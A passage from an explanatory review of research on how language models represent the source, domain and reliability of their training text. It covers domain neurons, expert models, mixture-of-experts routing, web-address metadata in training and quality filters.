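| C4 with 10% 4chan | 49.50 | 16.25 | 8.19 | 2.63 |

Without steering, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the C4-only model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the C4-only model under strong steering, and its general text prediction suffered less (a loss of 2.65 compared with 2.88). The benefit began to shrink once 4chan exceeded 10% of the training data. Steering along the probed directions clearly changed the output, as it must if the model uses them causally. However, these directions concern hostility, which does not determine whether a post is accurate.

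### Single neurons for kinds of text

The probes described so far combine many activation values. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) asked whether one neuron, a unit in a feed-forward network, could be enough. They used sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that give weight to at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe uses only the neuron that best predicts the label.

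They applied these probes to seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, a dataset that records where each document came from. They probed for nine of its sources, including patents, medical abstracts, court opinions and emails from the energy company Enron, as well as for human languages and programming languages.

Some neurons closely matched one kind of text. One responded to French, another to US patents and a third to code in the Go programming language. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron responded to it only in Go code. Its response therefore depended on the surrounding text as well as the word itself, which is stronger evidence that the model represents context than vocabulary differences alone.

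To test whether the models used these neurons, Gurnee's team set each one to zero and measured how well the model predicted text. Predictions got worse on the kind of text the neuron responded to and hardly changed on other text. In the smallest model, zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French by 8%. In the largest, which had over 40 times as many neurons, zeroing one raised it by only 0.2%, perhaps because other neurons carried similar information.

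A neuron can score well on a probe for one kind of text and still respond often to other kinds. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations in a larger body of text. Most of its other activations were on section headings, which were too rare among the probe's negative examples to lower the score. A patent neuron could likewise respond to technical descriptions outside patents. Early-layer neurons often respond to many unrelated phrases, which is one reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, like the one from the film-description study.

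Gurnee's team also looked for a neuron that responds to false statements, using true and false completions of factual sentences, but did not find one. Probes that used only a few neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% at the best layer. The team suspects that even this probe detected unexpected words rather than falsehood.

The models could represent truth across many neurons, and later truth probes have had more success. But the difference from patents fits how these models learn, because recognising a patent improves thousands of predictions in one document, while recognising a single false statement usually improves only a few.

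## Separate expert models trained on automatically discovered clusters

If recognising a domain improves thousands of predictions, a model trained mainly on that domain should predict its text even better. Several teams have tested this by dividing their training text into domains and training a separate expert on each. An expert may be a whole model or part of one. The first experiments divided the text by its known source. Later ones used a clustering algorithm instead, which showed how much the source labels had contributed.

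### Experts for known sources

DEMix, from 2021, had separate expert networks for each training corpus but shared the rest of the model across corpora. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) made each expert a complete model. They trained a "seed" model on mixed text, made eight copies and trained each copy further on one corpus, such as web text or US court opinions. To predict a word, they averaged the experts' predictions, weighted by Bayes' rule as in DEMix.

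Li and colleagues measured the results in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average penalty per token. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were picking from 15 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. At the largest size they tried, the separate experts averaged 14.6 across 16 domains, eight of which were new to them. With the same training compute, DEMix averaged 15.6 and an ordinary transformer 16.3. They also trained experts on random portions of the text. Those experts did poorly, so the advantage came from specialisation and not simply from combining several models.

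Complete separation also lets a developer remove a source. Deleting an expert deletes everything the model learned from that corpus, provided the seed model never trained on it. A developer could use this to drop a source they distrust, but they would have to judge its credibility themselves.

Dividing text by source requires source labels, and large web crawls often lack usable ones. Source labels also fix the number of domains in advance, because it is hard to split "web text" into ten parts or merge two corpora into one sensible category.

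### Clustering by word counts

*Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, the 2023 sequel by the same group, replaced source labels with clusters. Its algorithm, Cluster-Branch-Train-Merge, has six steps:

1. Turn each document into a list of word weights (tf-idf). In the textbook form, the weight of a word is its count in the document times log(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n the number that contain the word. A word found in every document gets a weight of zero. The team first deleted very common words, such as "the", and replaced all numbers with a single placeholder.
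2. Compress each list to 100 dimensions with singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, and rescale the result.
3. Find k cluster centres by balanced k-means. The algorithm assigns documents to centres so that the total distance is as small as possible and every centre gets the same number of documents. It then moves each centre to the average of its documents and repeats. The team did this on a sample (384,000 documents for one corpus) and afterwards put every other document in the cluster with the nearest centre.
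4. Make k copies of a seed model. The main experiments used OPT-1.3B, a model from Meta with 1.3 billion parameters.
5. Train each copy on one cluster, with no communication between copies.
6. To predict the next word, convert the text so far into a vector in the same way, measure its distance to every centre, and mix the experts' predictions.

The mixing weights in the last step take the place of p(D | context) in the sum over domains from the first section:

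p(D = j | context) ∝ exp(−dist_j² / T)

The temperature T controls how strongly the nearest cluster dominates. Suppose a sentence about zinc and malaria has squared distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 from the medicine, nutrition and football clusters. With T = 0.1, the three exponentials are e⁻² = 0.135, e⁻³ = 0.050 and e⁻⁵ = 0.007. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 71%, 26% and 4% (these total 101% because of rounding). If the three experts assign the word "parasite" probabilities of 10%, 4% and 1%, the mixture assigns it about 8.1%.

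With T = 1 the weights would be 38%, 34% and 28%, and the football expert would influence the prediction almost as much as the medical one. A set of 32 experts trained on 84 billion tokens of web text had a perplexity of 13.01 at T = 0.1, compared with 13.82 for a single model trained on the same amount. At T = 1 the experts' perplexity was 15.04, so badly chosen weights made them worse than the single model. Using only the four experts with the highest weights gave a perplexity of 13.05, so most of the experts were unnecessary for any given text.

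### What the clusters contributed

The team tested the method on C4, the filtered web crawl, and on S2ORC, a collection of academic papers from 20 fields. They compared the experts with a single model trained on as many tokens as all the experts combined. Experts trained on two or more clusters beat the single model on both corpora at every training budget. The best number of clusters grew with the amount of training text and reached 16 at the largest budget, 168 billion tokens. With more clusters than the best number for a given budget, each expert had too little text to learn from. The test sets contained only 200 documents per corpus, so small differences are doubtful, but the trend held across many budgets.

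The team also compared sixteen 1.3-billion-parameter experts with a single 6.7-billion-parameter model. With four experts used at a time, totaling 5.2 billion parameters, the group matched the larger model's perplexity on C4 with 29% of its training compute. That figure includes the compute for the original OPT training, so the reduction depends partly on how long Meta trained each size of OPT. Experts with 6.7 billion parameters each had a smaller advantage over a single model of that size.

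Three further experiments show that the gain depended on how the documents were clustered. When the team assigned documents to clusters at random, the experts did worse than the single model, and adding more random clusters made them worse still. Letting cluster sizes vary made little difference with 8 clusters but raised perplexity with 32, probably because some clusters became very small.

To compare clusters with true source labels, the team trained models on eight corpora, including Reddit comments, English Wikipedia and out-of-copyright books. Experts trained on eight clusters reached a perplexity of 8.3, compared with 8.4 for experts trained on the eight labelled corpora and 8.5 for a single model. Because these figures are rounded, 8.3 and 8.4 could be nearly equal. Each model also trained on only 5.2 billion tokens, and experts gain more with more training data. The result is evidence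 that clusters work about as well as source labels, but only weak evidence that they work better.

The clusters only partly matched the labels. In S2ORC, most environmental science papers fell into one cluster, as did most political science papers, while physics and computer science papers were each spread over several. Clusters can evidently improve prediction without matching the subject categories people use.

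The words closest to each cluster's centre suggest what it contains. Many C4 clusters correspond to topics, such as "music, album, band". Word counts can also pick out conversational writing. One cluster's top terms are "just, like, don, know, ve", where "don" and "ve" are left over from "don't" and "I've".

The algorithm achieved its gain without measuring whether any document was accurate. Dividing documents by vocabulary worked as well as dividing them by their true source. The clusters also existed before any expert had trained, so they show which divisions of text make prediction easier, but not how an ordinary language model divides text in its activations.

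In one variant, for classification tasks such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative, the team gave each expert eight examples with known answers and weighted the experts by how many they got right. This worked better than weighting them by distance. The score is only a crude measure of reliability, since it measures the experts' skill at a task, not the accuracy of the documents they learned from. It also requires people to supply the correct answers.

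### Do learned routers sort text by domain?

In Cluster-Branch-Train-Merge, the assignment of text to experts is complete before the experts start training. A mixture-of-experts model learns the assignment during training. Each layer has many small feed-forward networks, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for every token. Given a token's activation vector x, the router computes

g = softmax(W x)

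which turns one score per expert into a set of probabilities. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities and adds their outputs, weighted by g. The router learns W along with the rest of the network and gets no domain labels. If routers nevertheless discovered domains, medical text would go mostly to a few experts and legal text to a few others.

Early reports disagreed about whether experts specialize by domain. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) places the OLMoE paper (2024) among those that describe experts for broad domains such as biology or code, and the Mixtral paper (2024) among those that describe experts for particular tokens or syntax. Mixtral's developers measured what share of each expert's tokens came from each part of the Pile. The shares varied little, and the developers concluded that routing followed syntax more closely than topic,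 as Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde recount in *RouterInterp* (2026).

Load balancing partly explains this. Developers usually add a penalty during training to keep experts from sitting idle. Mixtral has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, so if the work is spread evenly, each expert processes a quarter of all tokens. OLMoE uses 8 of 64, so each processes an eighth. An OLMoE expert reserved for law would be underused unless about an eighth of the text was legal. Most experts must therefore handle several kinds of text, and it is not yet known whether those kinds are related.

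Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral analysis on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. For each expert E and each part u, they computed

preference = p(u | E) / p(u)

If code from GitHub makes up 8% of all tokens but 16% of one expert's tokens, that expert's preference for GitHub is 2. Some experts had strong preferences for GitHub or for scientific preprints, but most values were close to 1. The experts therefore don't divide into one group per source, though they could still have weaker preferences or specialize in domains that cut across the Pile's divisions.

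Lasy and colleagues also asked whether the things an expert responds to are related. They sorted all the sparse-autoencoder features into about 50 groups by meaning, then took the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection. An expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 groups on average in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for random features. The paper compares these results with a prediction of exactly one group for a true domain expert. That seems too strict, since a medical expert might well respond to anatomy, diseases and surgery, which could belong to three groups. Still, both averages were closer to the random figure than to one group.

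Load balancing may encourage this mixing. Developers often compute the load-balancing penalty over a small batch of documents. If a batch is mostly medical text, the penalty pushes the medical tokens across all the experts, which works against dividing the experts by domain.

#### Words, tasks and a core of shared experts

If a router chose experts based only on the token, its choices would be easy to predict from the token alone. In one OLMoE layer, predicting the routing this way gave a macro F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.74 when using autoencoder features, which also reflect context. In gpt-oss-20b, the scores were 0.30 and 0.73. Token identity therefore explains a good deal of the routing in OLMoE and much less in gpt-oss-20b, so the two early reports may each have been right about some models.

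Herbst and colleagues propose that experts specialise in small tasks. They had a language model describe each expert from the passages on which it had the largest effect. One OLMoE expert responded mainly to patents and legal documents, and another to unclosed brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. An expert in Alibaba's Qwen3 responded mainly to the administrative geography of Iran. To measure specialisation, they divided the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 groups and compared the tokens each expert promoted with the average for its layer. A score of 0 means the expert matches the average, and a score near 1 means it has almost no overlap with it.

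In OLMoE's late layers, the scores were much higher with 5,000 groups than with 10. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence against broad domain experts. Some of the increase comes from the measure, because splitting groups more finely almost never makes two distributions more alike. But an expert that covered biology evenly would score about the same with 10 groups as with 5,000, so the large increase suggests that these experts are narrower than a domain.

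Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, reached a more radical conclusion, namely that the same few experts do most of the work whatever the subject. They gave OLMoE, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which they merged into nine domains. For each pair of domains they compared the most heavily used experts, A and B, by Jaccard similarity:

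J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two sets of eight experts that share seven score 7/9, or 0.78. The average was about 0.87 in all three models, so two domains typically shared nearly all their leading experts. Groups of two to five experts received up to 70% of a layer's routing weight.

These numbers probably overstate the sharing. By default the study recorded routing only at the last token of each prompt, and multiple-choice prompts tend to end the same way whether the question is about law or chemistry. Models trained with load balancing also should not concentrate so much weight on a few experts over ordinary text. However, the team got supporting results on a sample of C4. When it switched off the shared experts in single layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12% in the layers it highlights. The model clearly needs these experts, but the team didn't switch off other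 experts for comparison, so the drop doesn't show that these matter more than others.

#### Domains inside the experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They examined individual neurons inside the experts of six models, including OLMoE and three versions of Qwen3, and scored each neuron by how much it contributed to the layer's output. The score depends on how strongly the neuron responds, how much weight the router gives its expert, and how much the neuron changes the output when it responds. The texts covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code.

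For each kind of text, they selected the top 6.25% of neurons. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, depending on the model, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The important neurons for a domain were spread unevenly over experts that also served other domains. Between 13% and 23% of experts held an unusually large share of a domain's own neurons, and the router sent those experts more tokens from that domain than from others. An expert can therefore receive more medical text than other text while still serving other domains, which would account for both the domain preferences that some studies found and the lack of clear boundaries that others found.

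When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with free text on the same subject, the two sets of neurons overlapped by only 35%, far less than for samples that shared a format. The 58% to 74% may therefore partly reflect recognition of the format or wording of particular datasets. Removing a domain's top neurons did show that the models rely on them to produce their output.

#### Training routers to follow documents

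FlexOlmo (2025) trains experts on predefined domains and then combines them into one mixture-of-experts model. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, tried to get a similar division without labels. Their model, also called EMO, has 127 routed experts per layer, plus one that is always active. During training, the model averages the router's probabilities over a whole document, keeps the experts with the highest averages, and restricts the routing of every token in the document to that pool. The size of the pool varies at random from one document to the next. This method requires only the boundaries between documents.

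When the team clustered tokens by how each model routed them, the standard model produced clusters such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, while EMO produced clusters such as "health, medical & wellness", "news reporting" and "U.S. politics & elections". The standard model apparently also balanced its load over many documents, so the batch problem cannot fully explain why its clusters followed word types.

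EMO can also answer questions on a subject fairly well using only the experts most relevant to it. For each subject in MMLU, the team kept the most relevant quarter of the experts and deleted the rest. Accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point in EMO and by more than 10 in the standard model. With an eighth of the experts, the losses were about 3 and 15 points. This is better evidence of what the experts do than a map of which text is routed to them, because it shows that the remaining experts contain most of what the subject requires. With all its experts, EMO did slightly better than the standard model on MMLU and somewhat worse on four other sets of tests.

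The team suggests that developers could watch which experts a model uses and look more closely if, for example, it answers a mathematics question with experts associated with low-quality web pages. Nobody has tested whether such experts are associated with the accuracy of pages or just their appearance. The cluster that combines medicine with wellness gives some reason to doubt that they reflect accuracy, since the two fields differ widely in how well their claims are supported.

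### Topic and format as separate axes

Most of these studies define domains by subject or by corpus, but format had a clear effect in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. WebOrganizer, which Wettig and colleagues built to sort web pages, gives each page one label for topic and one for format, a combination of style, purpose and venue. It would give the malaria article and the forum post from the first section the same topic, health, but label the article's format as academic writing and the post's as a type of discussion.

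The team wrote the 24 topics and 24 formats by hand, revising them after seeing how a large language model applied them to sample pages. It then trained two much smaller models to imitate the large model's labels and ran them over 200 billion tokens of web text. The labels depend on a page's web address as well as its text. Some topics and formats tend to occur together, such as software development and documentation. But most topics occur in most formats, so the team's k-means clusters, which mainly followed topic, missed most of the differences in format.

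Both kinds of label are useful for choosing training text. Wettig's team trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures of topics, used the results to predict which mixture would do best on two standard tests, and did the same for formats and for the k-means clusters. It then trained models with a billion parameters on the predicted mixtures. Average accuracy on nine tests rose from 51.6% with the original mixture to 53.2% with the cluster mixture, 53.4% with the format mixture and 53.7% with the topic mixture. Combining topics and formats gave 54.6%, which suggests that format provides useful information that topic lacks.

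The same experiments also tested filters that select "high-quality" pages. One widely used filter, FineWeb-Edu, scores pages for educational value and raised average accuracy to 54.2%. It favours certain topics and formats, so it also changed the mixture of both. When the team copied only that mixture, without the filter's preference for particular pages, they kept up to 84% of the improvement. A second filter, which looks for text resembling a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations, lost much more of its benefit in the same test, so some filters do respond to differences between pages of the same kind. But most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit came from favouring certain kinds of page, which can improve a model's test scores without any check on whether a given page is correct.

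## Web addresses added to the training text

Web crawls usually record the address of every page, but developers normally discard it and train only on the text. If a model can infer everything useful about a document's source from its words, adding the address to the training text should make little difference.

In the zinc example, the words "cohort", "oral" and "parasite" cut the penalty from 2.90 to 2.34. An address that identified the journal would cut it to 2.30 from the start, but would cut it by only 0.04 after those three words. An address should therefore matter mostly at the start of a document, unless it provides information that isn't in the text.

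### Training with the address, then without it

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* with a method called MeCo (metadata conditioning then cooldown). The metadata is each document's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, which is placed before the text for the first 90% of training. The model learns to predict only the document's own words, not the domain name. For the last 10%, the domain names are removed so that the model adjusts to working without them.

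The last phase is essential. A model trained with addresses throughout averaged 50.3% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning when the prompts had no addresses, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. With the last phase included, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% after 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so MeCo used 33% less data.

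Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. To estimate the noise, they ran the last 10% of ordinary training three times on different data, and the average score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Full runs probably vary more, because these three runs shared the first 90% of training. But MeCo also beat ordinary training at three other model sizes and on two other web corpora, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

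The tests contained no addresses, so the gain must come from what the model learned during training. Better prediction in general does not explain it, because without addresses MeCo's perplexity was 13.3 and the ordinary model's was 13.2. Having to work out each source from the text does not seem to have made the ordinary model worse at prediction, and it did worse than MeCo only on the test questions.

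### Hashed addresses

To find out what the addresses contributed, Gao and colleagues repeated the training with other labels.

| Label at the start of each document | Example | Average score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 55.7 |
| Domain name | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| Full address | domain name plus the path to the page | 56.8 |
| Hashed domain name | 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7 |
| Topic written by a language model | technology leader biography | 56.6 |
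| Ending of the domain name | org | 56.2 |

Hashing replaces each domain name with a random string. All pages from Wikipedia still share a label, but the label no longer contains meaningful words. Because hashed names worked as well as real ones, the team concluded that metadata helps mainly by grouping documents.

The gain therefore does not depend on the reputation attached to a source's name. Other pages may describe Wikipedia as reliable or unreliable, but none mention 7dsjuj3a-olp0. The model could still learn about reliability, because the string connects all of a source's documents. In principle, it could learn that the claims under one label agree with the rest of the training text more often than the claims under another.

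The topic labels make this explanation for the gain less likely. Biographies from careful and careless publishers got the same label, yet the labels worked almost as well as domain names. Grouping similar documents appears to be enough to produce most of the gain, whether or not the groups differ in accuracy.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise documents from useful sources, which would fit a synthetic experiment in which adding domain names limited the harm junk data did to the model's knowledge. They also suggest that it may instead learn a more structured representation of the training text with "no knowledge of the quality of each of the groups". The average scores are compatible with both hypotheses.

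Of the ten tests, TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring credibility. Its questions invite false answers based on common misconceptions. MeCo raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%, and hashed names raised it to 37.9%. But a higher score doesn't always indicate a better model. The ordinary model scored 39.1% after its first 16 billion tokens, and its score then fell. The model trained with addresses throughout scored 41.0%, although its average over all ten tests was by far the lowest. A high score may partly show that a model has learned less of what people commonly write, including their misconceptions.

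### Addresses in the prompt

Gao and colleagues also put web addresses in front of test questions, inventing a suitable one for each test, such as factquizmaster.com. The ordinary model's average barely changed, from 55.7% to 55.8%, while MeCo's rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. They then tried two real addresses with MeCo, this time without solved examples in the prompt. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, MeCo scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of the trivia site factmonster.com, and 53.6% with that of 4chan.

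MeCo had evidently learned associations with addresses that affect its answers. The ordinary model wrote less toxic text after Wikipedia's address than after no address, so it had learned some associations too, perhaps from addresses that appear within web text. These associations did not improve its test scores.

MeCo's associations do not necessarily involve reliability. An invented site has no record of accuracy, so the model could respond only to the words in the site's name, such as "fact" and "quiz". Pages on a trivia site also look more like test questions than 4chan posts do, and the model may have predicted a question followed by a conventional answer. A better test would compare two trivia sites with the same format but different error rates.

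In *KoCo*, Li, Cai and Shen (2026) argue that their model learned which kinds of source are reliable. They trained the MeCo model further on documents labelled by type of source, type of content and how long the information stays valid. On TruthfulQA, it scored 40.4% with a label for an official FAQ before each question, 36.6% with no label and 34.8% with a label for a personal opinion on x.com.

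However, the labels for content and lasting validity changed along with the source label, and an FAQ has the same question-and-answer format as TruthfulQA. When Li, Cai and Shen left the source label out of training, the average score over their ten tests hardly changed (53.43% versus 53.48%). Those tests had no labels in the prompt, so they don't show whether the source label caused the TruthfulQA result. Changing only the source label in the TruthfulQA prompts would test that.

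A web address can supply facts about a source that its text leaves out. For example, a local news story may never name its country, because its readers already know it. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles with and without the address, country and continent. They then asked questions such as which agency publishes census figures, naming a different country in the prompt each time, and counted how often a model's preference switched correctly.

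Training with metadata raised this rate from 6.0% to 7.8% in models with 1 billion parameters, and from 21.4% to 24.1% in models with 3 billion. Model size had a much larger effect than metadata. Each answer is true in its own country, so the model can use information about where text comes from in this way without representing how reliable any source is.

### Two studies of which labels help

Developers now use similar labels when training large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on documents labelled with their content type, language, domain and source. But two studies from EPFL, a university in Switzerland, have conflicting results on which labels are useful.

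In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. They compared the effects of adding full web addresses, educational scores, and topic and format labels from WebOrganizer to the text. In each run, 90% of the documents had a label, and the unlabeled 10% were mixed in throughout training.

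Only full addresses sped up training. When tested with five solved examples in each prompt, the model trained with full addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Its final average was 47.8%, compared with 46.7% for the ordinary model, 46.6% for a model trained with educational scores and 46.7% for one trained with topic and format information. Adding educational scores to the addresses lowered the average to 46.1%.

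Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi also tried MeCo's recipe and found no improvement over ordinary training. They suggest that the difference may come from the data, the models or the testing software. The data could matter because FineWeb-Edu contains only pages with high educational scores. Its publishers probably differ less than those in a broader crawl, so domain names would give a model less information about the text.

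The second study, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), used the same setup with more detailed labels. Its educational scores ran from 25 to 50, where the earlier ones had been 3, 4 or 5. The new scores raised the average to 47.3%, as did free-form descriptions of topic and format. Full addresses reached 47.7%, domain names alone 47.2%, and the rest of the address alone 46.9%. Both the publisher's name and the page description that often follows it therefore seem to contribute.

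Fan, Hashemi and colleagues conclude that labels need to be fine-grained. This must mean more than having many labels, because 26 educational scores helped, while WebOrganizer's 576 combinations of topic and format did not. The size of these gains is also uncertain. The team averaged three runs for each method that beat ordinary training, but the ordinary model's scores probably come from a single run, because they are identical to those in the first study.

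Part of the gain seems to require no information about the source. When the team put the same five new tokens in front of nearly every document, the average rose to 47.1%. In the last layer, the model's attention to these tokens differed between synthetic documents of low, medium and high quality, but not clearly between topics or formats. Because the tokens were always the same, any information about quality must have come from the document's own words.

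#### Probes for topic, quality and authorship

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues also trained probes on each layer to see what the models represented. The probes were small neural networks with three layers. They read the activations at a document's 100th token, or at its last token if it was shorter. Each had one of three tasks:

- Topic: choose among 20 subjects, using 20,000 FineWeb-Edu pages.
- Quality: choose among three educational scores, using 15,000 FineWeb-Edu pages.
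- Authorship: choose among 13 writers, using 2,157 articles from *The Guardian*.

At an intermediate layer, the ordinary model had the lowest accuracy on all three tasks. Models trained with addresses or free-form topic and format descriptions did best on authorship, while those trained with addresses or detailed educational scores did best on quality. No type of label had a consistent advantage on topic.

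The documents had no labels when the probes were run, so naming sources during training made these properties easier to decode from text alone. This suggests that ordinary training had not extracted all the information available in the text. Hewitt and Liang showed that neural-network probes can learn a good deal by themselves, but this is less of a problem when comparing these models, because they all had the same kind of probe. The team also got higher accuracy when it ran the topic and quality probes on the more capable Qwen2.5 models, so topic and quality probably also become easier to decode as models improve in other ways.

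"Quality" here means educational value. The scores come from a simple classifier trained to predict a language model's ratings of web pages, from "not educational" to "highly educational". Neither step compares a page's claims with reliable evidence, so a clear, textbook-like page about how zinc cures malaria could score higher than an accurate but badly written forum post. The probe results therefore show that the models represent features associated with educational writing. Accuracy may be one of those features, but the results don't separate it from the others.

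The authorship task holds the publisher fixed, since every article comes from the same newspaper. But writers may have favourite subjects as well as personal styles, and the probe could have used either to tell them apart without detecting whether one writer made more mistakes than another.

### Weaker inference from short prompts

In the first EPFL study, addresses helped only when the prompt included five solved examples. Without examples, the model trained with addresses averaged 46.9%, and the ordinary model averaged 46.7%. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found a possible explanation using artificial languages whose rules they controlled.

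Their program builds each sequence in five steps. At each step it replaces every symbol with two or three new ones, following one of two sets of rules. The five choices between rule sets produce 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. These choices are the metadata, and they affect the whole sequence, somewhat as genre affects a whole document.

The team trained transformers with none, one, three or all five of the choices provided as metadata. This metadata appeared before half of the sequences and was hidden for the other half. The team then used linear probes to predict the choices from the activations when no metadata was present. The chance of guessing all five correctly is 1 in 32, or about 3%. After five tokens, probes on the models trained with three or five choices performed at about chance level, while probes on the model trained without metadata did notably better. By 50 to 100 tokens, the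 gap had largely closed.

The team also gave each model the start of a sequence and checked how often the completed sequence was grammatical.

| Choices seen in training | After 5 tokens (%) | After 10 tokens (%) | After 25 tokens (%) | After 50 tokens (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| One | 80.2 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| Three | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
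| Five | 0.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

With five tokens, the models that had seen three or five choices almost always failed. With 25 or more tokens, the models that had seen one or three choices had a small advantage, but those that had seen all five had little or none.

Higuchi and colleagues explain the pattern by replacing the domain with the metadata in the sum over domains. A model trained with metadata gets direct practice at continuing a sequence of a known type but less at working out the type from the text. This hardly matters when a long prompt makes the type obvious, but the model does worse when a short prompt leaves it uncertain.

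The prediction losses don't fit this account well. Without metadata in the input, all four models had nearly the same loss at every position the team reported, including 0.887 at position 5. A model that could not tell the grammars apart should have predicted worse there. The models trained with metadata may have encoded the information in a form that a linear probe could not read, and generating a whole sequence may magnify small prediction errors.

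Even so, the grammar study shows that naming a source in training can make hidden properties harder to decode from short texts. This is compatible with the better probe results in *Beyond URLs*, because those probes read most documents at the 100th token, by which point the gap in the grammar study had largely closed. Probing the EPFL models after five or ten tokens would show whether addresses have the same effect in real text. MeCo's final phase without addresses might reduce that effect, but the grammar models performed poorly on short prompts even though half of their training sequences had no metadata.

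## How much a text's style reveals about the reliability of its publisher

Educational writing is often also accurate, so the quality probes on models trained with web addresses could have detected either trait or both. The more often the two traits occur together, the more a model that recognises only style will appear to track reliability.

Suppose half of all claims are written in encyclopedic style and half in forum style, and that 90% of the encyclopedic claims and 60% of the forum claims are true. A reader who judges only by style gives every encyclopedic claim a 90% chance of being true and every forum claim a 60% chance. This reader's average estimate is 78% for true claims and 66% for false ones. Shown a random true claim and a random false one, the reader would identify the true one 70% of the time by picking the encyclopedic claim, or guessing if both are in the same style.

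The reader scores claims by their style, which could easily be mistaken for knowledge of the facts. It gives a false encyclopedic claim a 90% chance of being true, the same as a true one and higher than a true forum post. It would also give 90% to claims from a careless encyclopedia that is right only 60% of the time. When a true claim and a false one are written in the same style, the reader does no better than chance at telling them apart.

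### A quality filter and news factuality

Developers often use automatic filters to choose "high-quality" web pages for training. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish reference text, such as Wikipedia, books and popular web pages, from ordinary web pages, and favoured pages that resembled the reference text. OpenAI did not release the filter, so Gururangan and colleagues built their own version for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). Their filter scores each document by the estimated probability that it is "high quality".

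To test whether the scores tracked reliability, the team used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets' factuality and political bias. They scored 9,900 news articles from outlets rated high for factuality and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085).

This null result is stronger than it may look. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap, across all scores, between the shares of the two groups that fall below a given score. With this many articles, a p-value of 0.085 corresponds to a gap of only about 2 percentage points, so the filter would have kept nearly the same share of reliable and unreliable news at any cut-off.

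The scores were also only weakly related to other kinds of quality. On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the scores had a correlation of 0.12 with the examiners' marks, so they explained only about 1% of the variation. The scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate were much more likely to pass the filter than essays about travelling in a group, which tended to include personal experiences. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, nonfiction and fiction scored higher than poetry and drama.

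The filter's scores did vary with writers' backgrounds. Gururangan's team used the filter to score articles from the student newspapers of 968 US high schools and compared each school's average with census data. Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. With other factors held constant, the team's regression predicts that a school in an entirely urban county will score 6.9 percentage points higher than one in an entirely rural county, whereas the test result implies that the average scores of reliable and unreliable news differ by at most about 2 points. But the regression explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and student journalism is an unusual kind of text.

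Newer filters, such as FineWeb-Edu and the one based on GPT-4 conversations, do not check claims against evidence either. But the language model whose ratings FineWeb-Edu imitates may have given lower ratings to pages it identified as false. Running the same 17,600 news articles through these filters would show whether they separate the two groups any better.

Articles may still contain information about their publisher's reliability, despite Gururangan's result. The filter in that study was trained to recognise reference text, and an unreliable outlet can use much the same vocabulary as a reliable one. A classifier trained on factuality ratings might find differences that the filter missed.

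### Predicting an outlet's factuality

In *Predicting Factuality of Reporting and Bias of News Media Sources*, Baly, Karadzhov and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to predict whether a news website's factuality was low, mixed or high, using 1,066 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. They collected 10 to 100 articles from each site, computed 141 features for each article (such as readability, sentiment and parts of speech) and averaged them across the site's articles. They also used each site's Wikipedia page, Twitter account, web address and traffic.

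Their follow-up, *What Was Written vs. Who Read It* (Baly, Karadzhov and colleagues, 2020), used 864 outlets and replaced the hand-made features with averaged BERT vectors. Both studies tested the classifier on outlets it had not trained on.

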